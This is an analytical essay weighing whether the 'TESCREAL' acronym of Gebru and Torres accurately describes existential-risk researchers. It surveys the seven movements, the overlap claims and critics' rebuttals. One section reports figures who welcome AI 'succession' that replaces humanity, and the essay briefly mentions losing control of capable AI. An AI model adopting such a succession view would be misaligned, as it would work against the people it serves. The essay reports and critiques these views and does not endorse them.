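# Does "TESCREAL" accurately describe what existential-risk researchers believe?

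## The seven movements and the field of existential-risk research

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined it in 2023. They argue that the seven movements, which they call the TESCREAL bundle, form one overlapping ideology. They say this ideology drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks) and much of the current alarm about human extinction. Their critics deny that the seven belong together in this way.

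The TESCREAL label is meant to cover some people whose job is to study human extinction. They argue, for example, that an engineered pathogen could kill most of humanity, or that developers could lose control of a very capable AI. If the label describes these researchers accurately, readers have some reason to treat their arguments as products of a single creed and to ask what purpose that creed serves. If it doesn't, readers have to judge each argument separately, the one about pathogens on the biology and the one about AI on the computer science.

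### The seven movements

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present human limits of body, mind and lifespan. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the biologist Julian Huxley seems to have been the first to use the word, in a 1957 book. The organised movement dates from the late 1980s. Bostrom wrote as a participant, having founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, with David Pearce in 1998. Max More, the other leading figure, repeats a 1990 definition in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, by which transhumanists want intelligent life to evolve beyond its current human form "by means of science and technology". Few people dispute this account of transhumanism. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, attacks the acronym but describes transhumanism almost as Torres does,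 down to the example of new senses such as echolocation.

Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement. More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and then the Extropy Institute. Bostrom dates the institute to 1992, while Cordeiro, a former director, dates it to 1990 in *The Principles of Extropy*. Extropians were optimistic about technology and, in the early years, mostly libertarian. Their email list reached more people than the institute did, and many people first met transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. Torres's June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, calls extropianism the only one of the seven movements that is mostly defunct. Torres keeps it in the acronym because it influenced the others.

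Singularitarianism is the expectation that self-improving AI will bring an abrupt break in history, together with the effort to cause or steer that break. The statistician I. J. Good gave the underlying argument in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine better than people at every such task could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The writer Vernor Vinge developed the idea in a 1993 paper, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it. Torres told Midlane (2025), in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, that a cohesive doctrine arose in the 1990s and early 2000s. Not all transhumanists accepted it, and Bostrom wrote in 2005 that some of them thought AI would probably never cause any very sudden change.

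In the acronym, cosmism means a modern doctrine whose main champion is the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who also popularised the term "artificial general intelligence". In *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), Goertzel looks forward to people merging with their technology, moving their minds into computers if they wish, and eventually engineering space and time themselves. An older Russian cosmism, which began in the late nineteenth century with the philosopher Nikolai Fyodorov, also hoped for space travel and for the bodily resurrection of the dead. The shared name causes confusion. Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL*, one of the first press articles on the acronym, explained the C entirely by the Russian thinkers.

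In the acronym, "rationalism" means the outlook of the community around LessWrong, a website the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. (Troy mistook this letter, too, for the older philosophical tradition that includes Descartes and Leibniz.) Rationalists hold that human reasoning goes wrong in predictable ways and that people can train themselves to reason better, for instance by putting numbers on their beliefs and weighing each outcome by its probability. Yudkowsky's slogan for this is "shut up and multiply". This approach led him to conclude, as critics like to point out, that fifty years of torture for one person would be better than a barely noticeable eye irritation for each of a large enough number of people.

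Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. The movement took shape around 2009 to 2011 among philosophers at Oxford, including William MacAskill and Toby Ord, and first focused on global poverty. Its best-known advice is that a graduate may do more good by earning a large salary in finance and giving the money away than by working for a charity. Sam Bankman-Fried followed that advice after a conversation with MacAskill, later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and is now in prison for fraud.

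Longtermism grew out of effective altruism in the 2010s. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes MacAskill's definition, by which making the long-run future go better is "a key moral priority" today. Strong longtermism holds that this is the overriding priority. Torres calls the two versions moderate and radical.

The argument for longtermism is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that 10^16 people will live in the future if humanity survives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10^10 lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people now alive. Estimates that allow for space settlement and digital minds go much higher, and Torres cites Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 people. The argument depends on treating it as a loss when a possible person never exists. People with a person-affecting view disagree, because they hold that an outcome is worse only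 if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

### Existential-risk research

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A common example of the latter is a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Extinction is fairly easy to define, but a loss of prospects is harder because it depends on what one hoped for. In Truthdig, Torres describes an existential risk as any event that would stop humanity from creating a posthuman utopia among the stars. A transhumanist might well understand humanity's prospects that way, but a volcanologist who worries about global famine need not.

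The field mostly covers hazards that other sciences already study: nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, AI, climate change, asteroids, and very large volcanic eruptions. Its methods also come mostly from those sciences. Astronomers survey the orbits of objects that pass near the Earth. Climate modellers estimate how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere after a nuclear war, and how far harvests would then fall. Computer scientists ask whether people can keep control of systems more capable than themselves. Philosophers and economists ask how much a society should give up now to reduce a small probability of an enormous loss, a question common to all these hazards.

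The institutions are just as mixed. A few university centres have focused on extinction, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which ran from 2005 to 2024. Some nonprofits combine research with campaigning, such as the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Government agencies and university departments do much of the work on single hazards, often without using the phrase "existential risk".

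Members of a movement share a view that they want to see prevail, whereas researchers in a field share a subject and can reach opposite conclusions about it without leaving the field. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Humanity+, 1998) sets out the view that transhumanists share, and someone who decides that nobody should enhance the human body is no longer a transhumanist. An astronomer who finds that asteroids pose almost no danger this century has still contributed to existential-risk research.

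So a person can belong to one of the movements without belonging to the field, and vice versa. Natasha Vita-More, a former president of the Extropy Institute, is an artist and designer whose transhumanism is about remaking the body. Torres wrote a book on the history of the science and ethics of human extinction and spent several months at the Cambridge centre. They say they used to be a TESCREAList, but they are now the best-known opponent of everything the word stands for.

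The movements and the field also overlap. The Transhumanist Declaration, in the version the Humanity+ board adopted in 2009, lists the reduction of existential risks among "urgent priorities" that deserve heavy funding. Bostrom, who helped write the original declaration, founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company DeepMind whom Torres calls a prominent TESCREAList, co-founded the Future of Life Institute as well as the Cambridge centre. But the involvement of these founders and funders does not by itself show what people who later worked at these organizations believe.

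### How the label arose

Gebru and Torres came up with the acronym while drafting a paper together. According to Torres in Truthdig, the motive was partly practical. The two kept having to list seven long words ending in "-ism", so Torres proposed joining the first letters, roughly in the order the movements appeared. *TESCREAL*, a page published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded after Google dismissed her, credits both of them and dates the acronym to 2023.

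The word spread well before the paper did, and Gebru used it often on social media. Troy's article came out in May 2023, and by mid-June the Financial Times, Business Insider and VentureBeat had used or looked into the term. The investor Marc Andreessen, an accelerationist (someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible and thinks the risk of catastrophe is small), put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. Academic writers picked it up too. *Views on AI aren't binary* (December 2023) reported it as one of the charges that AI ethics researchers bring against AI alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

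The journal First Monday published the paper, "The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence", in April 2024. For about a year before that, most readers knew the label from journalism and online argument and had no way to check the scholarship behind it. That may be one reason its meaning has stayed loose. Torres's Truthdig article alone defines "TESCREAList" in two ways, first as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle and later as anyone with links to more than one part of it. A development economist who gives to effective altruist charities and reads LessWrong fits the second definition but may reject transhumanism, cosmism and longtermism outright.

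### The race to build AGI and the study of extinction

Gebru and Torres use the bundle to explain two things, with different evidence for each. One is the race to build AGI. Their guiding question in the First Monday paper, as quoted in Jaiswal's summary *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), was "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?" They answered it using the writings of leading figures in that race, investigative reporting on money and connections between organisations, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. The abstract, most of which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, adds an engineering argument separate from the history: nobody can properly test a system for safety when its uses are undefined.

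*The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's introduction to the paper, also asks how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. According to Jaiswal, the paper says that not everyone who works toward AGI holds the TESCREAL worldviews. A digest by Globaia notes that many people working on AI do not know how close they are to them.

The claim also covers the outlook of people who warn about extinction. In Truthdig, Torres traces both the companies' ambitions and the "dire warnings" about AI to one worldview. On this account, people who expect AI to kill everyone and people who expect it to cure every disease are disagreeing within that worldview. The First Monday paper similarly calls utopia and apocalypse "two sides of the same coin". Later writers have relied on this part of the claim. *Whose Safety?*, a November 2026 paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, cites Gebru and Torres for the intellectual roots of the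 AI safety movement, which is a claim about researchers and campaigners more than about companies.

Either of the two claims could be true without the other. The founders of the AI companies might have taken their ambitions from singularitarian books that most people who study extinction have never read. Or many researchers might hold the beliefs in the bundle, while ordinary commercial rivalry would have produced the AI race even without those beliefs; Torres accepts that profit is part of the explanation for Microsoft and Google. Elon Musk's view of longtermism is therefore evidence about why some AI companies exist. It is very weak evidence about the beliefs of an epidemiologist who models pandemics at a university, and weaker still about those of an astronomer who tracks asteroids and has no part in building AI.

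## The case that the seven form one ideology

Gebru first approached Torres about a narrower subject than TESCREAL. She wanted to write about how eugenics, the project of improving humanity by selecting for supposedly better traits, had influenced the people trying to build AGI. As the two recalled in 2023, in Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the drafting soon got stuck. Every time they mentioned a leading figure, they had to list that person's movements and the institutes that linked them, and the argument got lost. Torres called this "unmanageable", and the acronym was their solution. The problem also helps introduce their case, because it would not have arisen if the seven movements were separate.

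### The same people in several movements

Torres's usual example of the overlap is Bostrom. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s. He expects a singularity, and he is a close colleague of Goertzel, the leading modern cosmist. He has close ties to the rationalists and the effective altruists, and his Future of Humanity Institute shared offices for many years with the Centre for Effective Altruism, that movement's main organisation. He also helped found longtermism.

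Some of these links are stronger than others. Bostrom has argued for transhumanism and longtermism in print, whereas Torres links him to cosmism only through a colleague. He also carried ideas from one movement to another. Torres says that Bostrom's first paper on existential risk defined the term by reference to transhumanism, and that a year later he widened the definition to include utilitarian considerations. (Utilitarians hold that people should bring about as much well-being as possible.) So existential-risk research took its central concept from someone involved in most of the seven movements.

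The First Monday paper has a table of leaders and organisations for the seven movements. Globaia's simplified digest, which follows that table, sorts them like this:

| Movement | Leading figures | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | Julian Huxley, Nick Bostrom, David Pearce, Max More | World Transhumanist Association, Extropy Institute, Alcor, Future of Humanity Institute |
| Extropianism | Max More, Tom Morrow, Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Extropy Institute |
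| Singularitarianism | Ray Kurzweil, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Singularity University, Singularity Summit |
| Cosmism | Ben Goertzel | SingularityNET, Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute |
| Rationalism | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel, Vitalik Buterin | LessWrong, Machine Intelligence Research Institute |
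| Effective altruism | William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Nick Bostrom, Dustin Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried | Centre for Effective Altruism, Open Philanthropy, 80,000 Hours |
| Longtermism | Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves, Elon Musk | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Future of Humanity Institute, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Future of Life Institute |

Five of these eighteen people appear in more than one row. Bostrom is in four, Yudkowsky is in three, and More, MacAskill and Ord are in two each. The digest probably understates the overlap. Musk appears only once, but Jaiswal reports that Gebru and Torres put both him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in several of the movements. Goertzel also appears only once, alone in his row, but Globaia notes that he took part in Extropianism too.

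The last row matters most for existential-risk researchers because it includes the Cambridge centre. Under this classification, a volcanologist there works for a longtermist organisation, regardless of their views on the far future.

### Shared communities and the two definitions

Gebru and Torres say that the overlap goes well beyond the leaders. Gebru explained the single acronym by saying that these people "all go to the same conferences" and take part in each other's movements. She recalled that someone had told her more than ten years earlier about an effective altruism conference where Thiel gave the keynote. As she heard it, his message was that anyone who wanted to save the world had to work on AI.

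Torres was part of the movement for about ten years and worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. They told Midlane that almost everybody they knew in the movement wore a tag asking for their body to be frozen quickly after death, in the hope of later revival.

This is first-hand testimony about one circle of people, and people can mix with a movement without sharing its beliefs. Shazeda Ahmed, who has studied the AI safety community and is critical of it, described in Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) meeting people in effective altruist merchandise who told her that they liked the community but did not agree with all of its ideas.

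The two definitions of a TESCREAList in Torres's June 2023 Truthdig article also differ in whether they require belief or association. The first is "someone who endorses most or all of this bundle", and the second is "anyone who's linked to more than one of these ideologies", with Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried as examples. Shared offices, conferences and funders can show that a person meets the second definition, but Gebru and Torres need evidence of what that person thinks to show that they meet the first.

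### The backbone and the galaxy brain

Part of that evidence is historical. Torres describes the seven as "a single entity extended across time", from the late 1980s to the present, with each movement growing out of earlier ones. Torres compares this to suburban sprawl, in which towns spread until the boundaries between them are no longer clear.

The sequence starts with the Extropians. Singularitarians kept the transhumanist hope and centred it on the intelligence explosion. Goertzel, a former Extropian, extended that hope from remaking people to remaking the universe. Yudkowsky, also a former Extropian, later founded LessWrong. According to Torres, rationalists tried to make themselves cleverer because a techno-utopia would take a great deal of clever work. Effective altruists then used the same tools on moral questions. In the early 2010s some of them considered how long humanity might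 last, perhaps another billion years on Earth and at least 10^40 years if it spread into space. They decided that the far future mattered most and became longtermists.

Torres therefore calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle, with extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations on it. Torres told Midlane that all the other ideologies emerged from the transhumanist movement. Torres calls longtermism the "galaxy brain" on top, using internet slang, usually mocking, for very grand reasoning. The label refers to how longtermists combine the main themes of the other movements in one account of what the future can and ought to be.

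The step from rationalism to effective altruism is the weakest in this history. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), an article on Torres's ideas, describes effective altruism as arising "in tandem" with rationalism, and the Oxford philosophers who started it were mainly concerned with global poverty. Gebru was also more cautious than Torres here. In the 2023 conversation she said that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists did not have to be transhumanists, though longtermists seemed to her very much like them. She saw in all seven movements a wish to maximise some quantity.

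### A shared future and a shared arithmetic

Gebru and Torres also argue that people in these movements look forward to much the same future. Goertzel expects uploaded minds to live in virtual worlds. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread outward until it has transformed the "dumb" matter of the universe. Bostrom's estimate of 10^58 future people counts digital people in computer simulations. Altman has said that building safe AGI matters because "galaxies are indeed at risk". In this argument, AGI is the quickest way to that future, because people could hand their remaining problems to it. In Torres's example, someone tells the machine to cure ageing, and it does so in about a minute.

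Torres calls this a religion for atheists. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead for later revival, replaces resurrection, and AGI plays the part of God or, if it goes wrong, of a demon. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard who has written a book on technology as a religion, sees the same parallels. In the First Monday paper, Gebru and Torres say the seven movements share four properties: this eschatology (doctrine of last things), common roots and communities, discriminatory attitudes, and influence. As evidence of influence, they point to current and former billionaires, including Musk, Thiel, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, who have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

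The movements also share a method, the rationalists' habit of weighing each outcome by its probability. In his best-known use of it, Bostrom supposed a 1 per cent chance that the future could hold 10^52 digital lives. He then valued lowering the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20, at a hundred billion times a billion human lives, or 10^20 lives. His premises give an even larger number, 10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

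Anyone who accepts such calculations will see ordinary disasters as small compared with extinction. Bostrom described the worst catastrophes of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Greaves and MacAskill wrote in a 2019 paper, quoted by Globaia, that one may simply ignore the effects of an action over its first 100 or even 1,000 years.

Torres thinks this reasoning is dangerous as well as mistaken. They said they left longtermism because they had begun reading scholars who were not white men, had found the arguments in population ethics weaker than they had hoped, and had studied utopian movements that turned violent. Torres says many of those movements combined a vision of paradise with broadly utilitarian reasoning, and that it is hard to rule out any means when the end is infinitely good. As a current example, Torres cites Yudkowsky, who was asked how many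 people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI. He answered that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

The most serious charge is eugenics, which was Gebru's starting point. She and Torres trace transhumanism to twentieth-century eugenicists such as Huxley and call the modern movement a "second wave" of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to control who had children, while those in the second would use technologies such as genetic engineering to change human beings within a single generation. Gebru and Torres say the modern movement also inherited the first wave's racism and preoccupation with IQ.

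### Doomers and accelerationists as two wings

Torres puts both of the seemingly opposite sides in the public argument about AI inside the bundle, with the Future of Life Institute somewhere between them. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky think that AGI will kill everyone if anyone builds it under present conditions, and accelerationists such as Andreessen disagree. Torres says the two camps give different odds of disaster but want AGI for the same purpose. In December 2023 Torres compared effective altruism with effective accelerationism, a movement for rapid and unregulated AI development, and concluded that their visions of the future are "more or less identical", a line that DAIR quotes.

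On this account, the same person can be desperate to build AGI and terrified of it, because even the fear of AGI comes from the hope for it. If an AI catastrophe killed all eight billion people alive, a longtermist would see most of the loss in the trillions of people who would then never be born.

Gebru finds this pattern in the history of the companies. DeepMind's founders set out to build AGI with money from Musk and Thiel. When Google bought DeepMind, Musk and others were alarmed and started OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff later decided it was not careful enough and left to found Anthropic. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched a new AI company, xAI, the same year. Gebru therefore thinks Musk has been consistent, warning of an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company. *Whose Safety?* similarly argues that fear of the apocalypse has made members of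 the bundle want to build AGI first.

This is good evidence about founders and investors. It applies less easily to scientists who came to fear AI without having been part of the movements, such as the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Gebru said neither had been in the bundle, and that Bengio, whom she knew, became a doomer "all of a sudden" after talking to Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. She wondered whether scientists like to feel they are saving the world, and said such cases were why she thought of the bundle as a secular religion. But Bengio and Hinton may have changed their minds because AI systems improved faster than they had expected, and Gebru gave no evidence against that explanation.

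Torres restated the two-wings argument in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Andreessen blamed the leaders of an "apocalypse cult", and Yudkowsky put some of the blame on the accelerationists. Torres told Religion News Service that "family disputes can be vicious" but that the family members "share most everything else". Torres also counted effective accelerationism as part of the bundle, although it has no letter in the acronym. Its supporters and the effective altruists disagree about timing, Torres said, because many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence yet, but both groups want to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies.

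### Profit as the other half

Gebru and Torres accept that companies also want to make money. In the 2024 interview with Hendrix, Torres said that the profit motive alone explains the behavior of fossil fuel companies, but that it is "only half of the picture" for AI companies, or perhaps less than half. Torres distinguishes the investors from the founders. Google, Microsoft and Amazon put billions of dollars into AI because they expect a return. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, however, founded DeepMind after fairly long involvement in the TESCREAL movement, where they had encountered the idea that superintelligence would be the turning point of history. Torres makes the same claim about the origins of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Without the ideologies, Torres said, "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

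### The charge that some would welcome humanity's replacement

Since 2025 Torres has concentrated on a more serious accusation, that many people who talk about saving humanity would accept its disappearance. Torres's April 2025 Truthdig article, *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, sets out the argument, beginning with a distinction between descriptive and normative claims. Many people in Silicon Valley make the descriptive claim that digital beings will take over from biological ones whether anyone likes it or not, which a person can believe and still regret. Musk, for example, has written that humanity increasingly looks like a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

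Others add that the takeover would be good, and Torres quotes several of them. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Richard Sutton, an influential computer scientist, says that people should prepare for "succession to AI" and embrace it. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, thinks the ultimate moral aim of AGI should be a "worthy successor", a mind so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it govern in their place. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who opposes such views, reports hearing them often. At one lunch in Palo Alto, young AI scientists told him that having human babies was unethical because parents become committed to the child instead of to the AI of the future.

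Torres also includes Yudkowsky, who wants the race to AGI stopped. In an interview, Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences who cared about each other and had fun, but he also said that nobody faces that choice now. The remark is strong evidence that he does not value the survival of the human species above everything else, but it does not show that he is working to replace humanity.

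Later in 2025 Torres made a more general version of the argument, which Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes. Pro-extinctionists think that posthumans should replace our species. "Extinction neutralists" think that it does not much matter whether our species survives once posthumans exist. Torres says that views in the TESCREAL movement fall between these two "almost without exception", and argues this at more length in an entry for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia*.

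The argument depends on what counts as extinction. Torres holds that *Homo sapiens* goes extinct if posthumans replace it, even if they are our descendants. Many longtermists would call the same event a success for humanity, and reserve "extinction" for a future with no worthwhile successors. Torres can therefore accuse people who campaign against extinction of accepting it in Torres's sense. Torres made this accusation against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in October 2025, over their new book. Truthdig summarised Torres's article as saying that the two hide a "radical transhumanist agenda" behind their concern for AI safety.

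Extinction neutralism is the part of the charge most likely to apply to ordinary researchers, because a person can be neutral without ever having praised artificial successors. That also makes it hard to establish from public statements. Torres mostly quotes founders, investors and well-known writers, and few researchers have said in print how much they would mind if posthumans replaced *Homo sapiens*.

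In 2026 Torres has applied the argument mainly to AI companies. Torres told Religion News Service that Anthropic is "essentially an EA company", with many founders and early backers from effective altruism, and that even the best outcome of the AGI race would end with our species eliminated. Altman denied any such aim in May 2026, writing that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", not their replacements. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) starts from that assurance and discusses the push to digitise the world, including human beings. Altman had earlier predicted that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants". That prediction is compatible with his denial if a person merged with a machine is still human, but Torres thinks such a being would be something else.

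## The case that the label misdescribes the people it names

Most of the published objections to the label come from people with ties to one of the seven movements. James Hughes is a longtime transhumanist. Ozy Brennan wrote for Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog is an effective altruist, and Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong. They have reason to resent the label, but they also know firsthand what people in these movements think, as does Torres, who spent years inside them.

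### The objection from left-wing transhumanists

Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh published *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* in June 2023, about six weeks after the first press articles on the acronym. They argued that Gebru and Torres had combined philosophies with incompatible tenets, and that the result followed the pattern of a conspiracy theory. They say Gebru and Torres imagine a "cabal of Silicon Valley elites" with a worldwide network of companies, universities and nonprofits, and then connect anyone who holds these ideas to eugenics, racism and right-wing politics.

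Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which he founded with Bostrom in 2004. He and his colleagues call themselves technoprogressives, meaning that they want technology to transform human life under democratic control. According to IEET's *The Technoprogressive Agenda After Fascism*, the institute has promoted a universal basic income for a time when machines take people's jobs, worked on how to regulate human genetic engineering, and tried to resist "millennialist fever dreams". In *Four political futures*, the futurist David Wood separates technoprogressives from technolibertarians and sides with the technoprogressives. Technoprogressives are also concerned about extinction. Hughes writes in *EcoSocialism and the Technoprogressive Perspective* that their 2014 declaration called on them to join movements working to reduce existential risks.

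Hughes has a political interest in the argument, because left-wing transhumanists lose their audience if readers on the left decide that transhumanism belongs to the billionaires. He and Sennesh say that they share some of Gebru and Torres's criticisms, certainly those of the elites, but that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignored. They made the same argument on Bungacast's podcast *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which covered the faults of the acronym, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what might replace it.

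Transhumanism has a progressive wing, though nobody seems to know its size. In Technoprogressive Hub's *Left Transhumanism*, Hughes interviews Luis Arroyo, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America and vice chairman of the New York Transhumanist Party. A hostile blog post, *James Hughes Flogs for Robot Cult* (2009), called supporters of a basic income "a vanishingly small minority" of self-described transhumanists. If that opponent's impression was right, the faction Gebru and Torres overlooked was too small to change their picture of the movement's politics. The left futurists' whole project also faces an objection. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* treats "up wing" thinking, which replaces the contest between left and right with one over technology, as a utopian abstraction that has influenced authoritarian politics.

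The conspiracy charge fails against Gebru and Torres because their argument does not require members of the bundle to have coordinated, secretly or otherwise. It relies on books, conferences and job histories that anyone can look up. The charge fits Troy better, since he linked the TESCREAL ideologies to Eurasianism, a Russian nationalist doctrine, and to Vladimir Putin's agenda. He also named Bankman-Fried among the people whose views were merging with right-leaning movements, although Bankman-Fried gave millions of dollars to Democratic politicians.

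The claim that the ideologies have incompatible tenets is logically wrong. Bostrom has defended both transhumanism and longtermism for many years without contradicting himself. The disagreements are mostly over what to do. Early Extropians trusted technology to turn out well, while Yudkowsky wants AGI research stopped. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL acronym?*, Torres attributes such disagreements to the "narcissism of small differences" and compares the seven ideologies to places on a large wall map. The ideologies look distinct but overlapping from close up, and like one place from across the room. Torres places themself and Gebru more than five feet from the map.

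Torres compares Yudkowsky with Gil Verdon, a founder of effective accelerationism, and finds "only one significant difference" between them, which is that Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to have human values.

But AI alignment research is entirely about that one difference. If a superintelligence with alien values killed everyone and then settled the galaxy, Yudkowsky would regard it as the worst thing that had ever happened. Verdon, as Torres describes him, would have no objection so long as the machine was conscious. A historian of Silicon Valley may have good reason to ignore such differences, but someone who wants to know what existential-risk researchers believe has to consider them.

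### Accepting one idea and accepting all of them

Brennan's main charge is that Torres treats anyone who believes one of these ideas as believing the rest. Brennan grants that Silicon Valley's arguments about AI rest on shared premises, but says people can take part in those arguments without accepting every premise. An effective altruist, for example, may conclude that advanced AI is dangerous and still reject transhumanism and extropianism.

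Some of Torres's writing supports the charge that the label misdescribes people. In June 2023, in Truthdig, Torres called the TESCREAL worldview the backdrop to "the entire debate" between doomers and accelerationists. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Against TESCREALISM*, quotes a thread in which Torres said that the people in the bundle want to create digital consciousness and colonise the reachable universe. Torres has also written that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that the only reason many don't use the word is that the belief is so common there. Torres had no survey to support this, and neither did a LessWrong reader who guessed that the true figure was 5 to 10 per cent of adults in the area and under 20 per cent of technology employees.

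Torres rejects the charge, saying that they and Gebru "have never claimed that all TESCREALists are the same" and that they would not count some effective altruists as TESCREALists. They also now give a stricter test than either of their 2023 definitions. A TESCREAList must hold a "posthuman eschatology", by which Torres means the belief that people ought to create one or more new posthuman species. Torres adds that Gebru may interpret the term differently. One reader who replied to Brennan on an effective altruist forum thought the criticism was accurate but that Torres had begun to take more care.

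Under the stricter test, Brennan's example no longer counts against the label, because an effective altruist who fears AI and has no wish for posthumans is not a TESCREAList. But the label becomes much harder to apply, since a job at a particular institute or an account on LessWrong no longer settles whether it fits. The stricter test also raises the question of why anyone needs the acronym. Another LessWrong reader suggested calling these people posthumanists, and Torres answered that academics already use that word for something else, and have even applied it to Torres.

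### Thought experiments and plans

Brennan also accuses Torres of treating thought experiments as plans. The best example is Yudkowsky's comparison of torture with a large number of people each getting a speck of dust in the eye. He needs two assumptions to prefer the torture: that a speck does some harm, however slight, and that harms to different people add up. Let *s* be the harm of one speck and *T* the harm of the torture. Then *N* specks do more harm than the torture once *N* is greater than *T*/*s*. That ratio may be enormous, but it is finite, so some number of specks is worse.

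Yudkowsky's thought experiment involves more people than there are atoms in the universe, and Brennan points out that nobody will ever be able to harm so many. Philosophers construct cases like this to find where a principle conflicts with our intuitions. They also ask whether one should rescue one child or ten embryos from a burning building, and nobody takes the question as a sign that they want such a fire to happen.

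The torture case, then, is no evidence of what Yudkowsky intends. But Torres could make a good reply, that strong longtermists give advice using the same rule of adding up effects over enormous numbers of people. When Greaves and MacAskill wrote that one may ignore an action's effects over its first hundred years, they were discussing how to choose between real actions.

Joshua Rust and Eric Schwitzgebel found that professional ethicists mostly ignore their own conclusions outside the classroom. Effective altruists and rationalists act on some of theirs, and Brennan concedes that this is where the danger lies. People in these movements talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once its conclusions become monstrous. Brennan admits that they have trouble giving a principled reason for stopping where they do.

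The same dispute arises over tiny probabilities. In a "Pascal's mugging", a stranger promises an immense reward in return for your wallet. If the promised reward is large enough, a person who always maximises expected value must accept, however unlikely the stranger is to pay. Torres objects to Bostrom's arithmetic on similar grounds, because it gives a minute cut in extinction risk more weight than the certain deaths of many living people. Brennan replies that philosophers in these movements generally regard such results as paradoxes to escape, and cites a paper by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. The paper shows that they take the problem seriously, but it is a little awkward for Brennan because they prove that every way of valuing gambles has some consequence that is hard to accept.

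Brennan's better point is that people who work on AI risk don't think the probability is tiny. Most models by people worried about AI predict very advanced AI long before 2100. If someone puts the chance of AI killing everyone at just 1 per cent, the expected toll among the eight billion people alive today is 80 million deaths. That is an emergency even on a person-affecting view, because the toll doesn't include anyone yet to be born.

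Brennan concludes that Torres and the longtermists disagree about facts, and that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is true for large risks but not for small ones. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an expected 8,000 people alive today, compared with 10^10 lives in the longtermist calculation. Someone who prioritizes such a small reduction over fighting malaria probably does so for longtermist reasons.

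Brennan finds little that looks extreme in the conduct Torres cites, which includes raising funds, taking part in government and advising people on how to talk to journalists. Torres also objects to effective altruists taking jobs at Jane Street, a trading firm, so they can give their pay away. Brennan thinks the firm is at worst useless, and notes that 80,000 Hours, the movement's careers charity, has consistently advised against harmful jobs.

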